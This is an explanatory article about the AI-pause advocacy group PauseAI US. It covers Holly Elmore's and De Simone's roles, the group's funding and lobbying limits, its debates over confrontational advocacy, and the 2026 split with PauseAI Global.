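According to Goldman, Holly Elmore has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology, organized for effective altruism at Harvard from 2014 to 2020, and then studied wild animal welfare at the research group Rethink Priorities. She founded PauseAI US after a March 2023 open letter called for a six-month halt to training the largest AI models. In a short Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, she writes that after the letter she saw an approach nobody was trying. Like De Simone, she had organized effective altruists at a university and worked on another cause before AI.

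### Who did what

In late 2024, Elmore led PauseAI US from the San Francisco Bay Area while De Simone lobbied in Washington. Lee Green, who had more than 20 years' experience in consulting, had just taken over operations. Elmore said in PauseAI US's 2024 appeal that she expected this to free her from administration to concentrate on strategy and fundraising.

De Simone's job depended on that fundraising. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major backer of AI safety work, had given the group nothing in its main round. Elmore wrote that at its smallest, PauseAI US would be just her, on a salary she could live on, and that she had already given much of her pay back to the organization. One donor then reported giving $90,000, apparently most of the $100,000 the appeal raised, and without that donation De Simone might not have stayed in Washington for long.

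Elmore also had to keep the lobbying within the tax rules for charities. She estimated that PauseAI US could spend roughly 20% of its budget on lobbying, or about $60,000 a year. The average salary on its payroll was about $87,000, so a full-time lobbyist's salary alone could have exceeded the limit if all his work had counted as lobbying, but much of it probably didn't. Under federal rules, a treaty counts as legislation only once the government starts negotiating it, so De Simone could ask for one without using up the allowance, but urging a senator to vote for a bill counted toward it. Elmore had applied to set up a sister organization, PauseAI US Action Fund, to raise money for lobbying without this restriction.

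The division of work seems to have shifted since then. In 2024 PauseAI US described its two main activities as protesting and lobbying. It now describes them as building a grassroots movement and lobbying, and De Simone works on both. He recruits local leaders and arranged the congressional meetings at PauseCon, so he is more of an organizer and less of a lone lobbyist than in his first months. Elmore still speaks for the group in the press and sets its public tone. PauseAI US doesn't seem to have published a newer account of who does what, so this description is based on what the two of them do in public.

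### Elmore's opinion of De Simone

The commenter who questioned De Simone's experience in November 2024 was confident that PauseAI US could run protests but less sure about its lobbying. Elmore acknowledged that De Simone was young and "hasn't had many years of experience at anything", but wrote that he had the kinds of experience she wanted. She called him excellent at educating people, building bridges and managing a large network, and praised his tact and earnestness. She hoped to develop his talent and make him the foundation of the lobbying program.

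Elmore had hired him and was asking for money to keep paying him, so her reference isn't independent. She also gave no examples. But she volunteered how little experience he had, which she probably wouldn't have done if she only wanted to reassure donors. Her list of his strengths is unusual for a lobbyist because it leaves out contacts in Congress and expertise in AI policy. A former canvasser was still a sensible hire for Elmore, who said in the same discussion that there was no substitute for slow grassroots work and complained that effective altruists tend to drop a cause once it involves a long fight against an opponent.

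PauseCon later gave some support to Elmore's claim about managing a network, since De Simone handled the scheduling himself. There is less evidence about building bridges, and it comes from an online argument. At AI Safety Camp, a program for volunteer research teams, De Simone had worked with people from outside PauseAI US on a project making the case for grassroots outreach to Congress. One of them later objected to how Elmore was treating another team member, whom she had apparently accused of threatening not to care about AI risk. The objector said this teammate agreed with Elmore's core strategy and would be worth considering if she wanted to hire someone else in Washington.

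By her own account, Elmore had lost patience with effective altruists. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she describes spending a lot of time answering demanding questions during the previous year's donation election, a vote on how to divide a pot of money. PauseAI US ranked well but won none of it. She no longer thought it was worth her energy to convince effective altruist readers, and predicted that the movement would split into camps supporting and opposing the AI industry. De Simone has more reason to stay on good terms with effective altruists, because he exchanges advice with people at other AI policy groups, and they are common in that field.

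### Why an outspoken group might help moderate ones

In making the case for PauseAI US, Elmore argued in 2024 that it complements groups that lobby more cautiously because it makes their requests seem "more reasonable and safe". Scholars of social movements call this the radical flank effect. For example, a congressional aide who has just heard De Simone ask for a worldwide halt may find it mild when another group asks only for safety tests.

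This means De Simone's meetings could be useful even if no office ever supports a treaty, but it also makes the theory hard to test. PauseAI US can claim to have made a testing law look moderate if Congress passes one, or say the Overton window hasn't moved far enough yet if Congress does nothing.

De Simone makes his radical request in a conventional way. His reassuring vocabulary probably makes offices more willing to see him again, but it also makes the request sound less extreme. The volunteers at PauseCon went further and proposed both the treaty and a moderate fallback in the same meeting. That is closer to ordinary bargaining than to Elmore's picture of two groups with different jobs. It could still work, but if volunteers retreat to the fallback quickly, an aide may conclude that they never expected to get the treaty.

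A more extreme group can also hurt PauseAI US if an aide lumps all the groups together and dismisses them because of it. Stop AI, a separate protest group, made national news last year when a member of its legal defense team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage. Goldman reports that the group then lost momentum after an internal dispute in which a co-founder reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. The group says that it removed the co-founder and has always been nonviolent. A group like that probably makes PauseAI US look moderate to people who follow the subject closely and dangerous to people who don't.

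Elmore's style is harsher than the theory requires, because a group can ask for a radical policy without condemning anyone. She has written on X that it is wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in what they are doing. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her, recounts that she responded "Sellout" when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a long, anguished post explaining his decision to join Anthropic. The interviewer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, but after reading Elmore's reply began to wonder whether that sympathy had been too forgiving.

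That is one person reconsidering, which is roughly what Elmore hopes for. By one critic's summary, she defends public condemnation on the grounds that the situation is an emergency, polite criticism is too easy to ignore, an angry confrontation can be the first step toward changing someone's mind, and calling people out brings in donations and recruits. The critic pointed out that none of this shows that condemnation moves the Overton window, and doubted that it had worked well in animal advocacy, a field Elmore knows. The criticism seems right, because recruits and donations, though real benefits, come from people who already agree, and De Simone has to persuade people who don't.

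### Confrontation and courtesy at PauseCon

In a talk at PauseCon, Elmore called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", in contrast to the courtesy taught at the workshop. Connor Leahy told the volunteers about a notoriously rude aide who had asked whether he was one of the idiots who wanted China to win. Leahy had agreed that stopping unilaterally would be dumb and said that the answer was to negotiate, as in the Cold War. The aide reportedly became curious.

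The MIRI attendee noticed "some dissonance" between Elmore's talk and the rest of the training, but thought it was brief and noted that nobody told volunteers to shout at people on social media. Neither Elmore nor De Simone has described the dissonance as a disagreement between them. The two approaches can be compatible, since PauseAI US refuses to work with AI companies but needs help from lawmakers, and its only objection to most lawmakers is that they have ignored the problem.

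De Simone's speech at the Capitol was full of moral judgment too, but he aimed its harshest lines at the companies and at the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. Elmore also judges individuals by name. An aide who liked De Simone can quickly find her posts, and De Simone would have difficulty saying that they are only her personal opinions. According to one commenter, Elmore herself holds that they represent the organization, on the principle that "the founder is the startup".

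### The break with PauseAI Global

PauseAI Global's website had presented PauseAI US as part of its network. By September 1, 2026, however, a supporter had posted an email in which PauseAI Global's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, announced that the organization "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership".

In the passages that readers quoted, Fournes gives a practical reason to avoid attacking people's character, in addition to his objection that such attacks conflict with nonviolence. He thinks the AI safety community is starting to change its mind about a pause, and he wants to make it easy for people with other views to come round. PauseAI, the international group, had already rejected personal attacks in an earlier article, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, and credited lawful, peaceful campaigning with bringing decision makers to its side.

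When da Rui and Fournes appealed for money for PauseAI Global earlier in 2026, a reader objected that nobody could evaluate the organization without knowing what PauseAI US was doing, and that one line calling PauseAI US a distinct entity was not enough. A staff member promised to say more later. At the time, PauseAI Global had only enough money to last until October. One commenter on the email suspected that PauseAI Global was trying to placate large funders whom PauseAI US had angered. That may be part of the explanation, but the earlier article suggests that PauseAI Global also believed what it said.

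Many readers who disliked Elmore's conduct still rejected the nonviolence argument, because they saw judging people's character as part of deciding whom to trust. Some thought the main problem was that her judgments were sometimes inaccurate or poorly argued. Others thought that individuals could judge people's character but organizations should not, because supporters tend to repeat whatever an organization says. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, declined to endorse every reason in the email but said that in PauseAI Global's place he would be "frantic to sever ties".

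Elmore's defenders replied that if AI companies are risking everyone's lives, it would be strange to treat their employees as respectable colleagues. One argued that a lasting halt probably requires AI research to become taboo, which polite disagreement is unlikely to achieve. Several thought the movement could benefit from both a friendly organization and a hostile one.

The sharpest argument was about criminal trials. In a blog post, Elmore had imagined the public turning on AI developers after a near-disaster. She compared their likely defense, that they had broken no law, to one used by the defendants at Nuremberg. Critics took this as a call to punish people under laws that didn't exist when they acted. Defenders answered that a trial is the lawful alternative to violence. Asking for a trial isn't a call for violence, but it is a poor way to win over people inside the companies. De Simone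 needs some of those people because his case to Congress relies heavily on warnings from AI executives and researchers, who may be less candid if the campaign quoting them also wants them put on trial.

### What it meant for De Simone's work

The quoted passages of the email don't name De Simone. "Current leadership" could include an organizing director, but the objections that readers discussed concerned Elmore's public statements, not lobbying or local groups. De Simone doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the break, and neither he nor Elmore appears to have published a formal reply to Fournes.

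De Simone's daily work did not have to change much, because PauseAI US already ran independently. PauseAI US calls local organizing the "heart and soul" of its movement, and there is no public sign that its local groups left after the email. Recruitment is more at risk. Fournes wrote that PauseAI Global looked forward to working with supporters based in the United States, so it may compete for the volunteers De Simone is trying to recruit. PauseAI Global can offer them practical help. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer from one of its smaller national groups described sending an experienced member to a newcomer's first meeting with a politician, much as De Simone's volunteers paired up in Washington.

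The shared name makes the dispute harder for both sides. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because they assumed it endorsed Elmore's approach. The supporter who posted the email worried that American volunteers would no longer know where to direct their efforts, and another reader predicted that PauseAI US might run out of money as donors backed away. De Simone may also have to explain the dispute to congressional aides, who could easily find out that PauseAI has disowned his organization.
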